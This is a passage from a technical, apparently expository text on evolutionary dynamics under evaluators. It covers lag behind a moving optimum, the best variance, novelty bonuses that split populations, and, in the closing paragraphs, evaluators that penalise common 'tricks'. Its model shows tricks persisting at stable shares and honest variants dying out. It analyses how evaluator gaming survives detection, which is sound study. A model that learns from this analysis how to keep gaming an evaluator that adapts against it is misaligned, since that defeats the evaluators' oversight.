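With c = 2, V = 0.01 and v = 0.001 per generation, the lag is 0.05. If selection has reduced the variance to 0.0005, the lag grows to 1. A population that has lost its variety through strategy collapse may therefore do well on the current test but adapt slowly to the next one.

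Too much variance lowers average fitness because it scatters variants further from the mean. The average loss of fitness is cV/2 from this scatter plus cL²/2 from the lag. Substituting for L and minimising the total gives a best variance of (2v²/c²)^(1/3), or about 0.008 in the example. If the optimum moves eight times as fast, the best variance is four times as large.

A population that must wait for rare mutations can hardly follow a moving optimum. In the canonical equation, half the supply of mutations times the step variance replaces V. For the population of 10,000 that evolved at a speed of 0.00000025 per lifetime, this product is 0.00000125, and the formula gives a lag of 400.

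### Evaluators that react to the population

A moving optimum cannot maintain two types if its movement does not depend on the population, because all variants face the same test at any moment.

A reward for novelty, by contrast, makes selection frequency-dependent. Suppose that quality is −½ · c · x² and the breeder adds a bonus of up to a for differing from the residents. If w is the distance over which the bonus builds up, a rare mutant y among residents x has an invasion fitness of

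f(y, x) = −½ · c · (y² − x²) + a · (1 − e^(−(y−x)²/(2w²)))

The bonus leaves the canonical equation unchanged, as does the bell-shaped competition term of Ispolatov and colleagues, so the population still evolves towards 0. But the curvature there is a/w² − c, so the population splits if a/w² is greater than c. With c = 1 and a = 0.1, it stays together if w is 0.5 and splits if w is 0.2. A small bonus for slight differences can therefore split a population that a larger but more gradual bonus would leave intact. In the example with w = 0.2, the two branches stop at about ±0.14 if the bonus depends on the average similarity to the whole population.

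The result changes if the breeder measures novelty against an archive of all past variants. A type that has become rare is still in the archive, so its rarity does not help it recover. The novelty bonus then favours a succession of new types instead of maintaining old ones.

An evaluator that learns to catch common tricks also makes selection frequency-dependent. Suppose a trick raises a variant's growth rate by 0.1, and the evaluator imposes a penalty of 0.5 times the share of the population that uses it. The trick spreads when rare and declines when common, so its share settles at 20%. If the evaluator bases its penalty on an average of past shares that reaches back more than about three generations, the share overshoots 20% and oscillates before settling. To eliminate the trick, the evaluator would have to impose a penalty greater than 0.1 even when hardly any variants use it.

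An evaluator that keeps getting better at catching whichever trick is more common can maintain two tricks in the population. Suppose the tricks add 0.10 and 0.08 to growth when rare, and each loses its benefit in proportion to its own share. They settle at about 56% and 44%, where each still adds 0.044. An honest variant without either bonus would die out, even though the evaluator keeps adapting.
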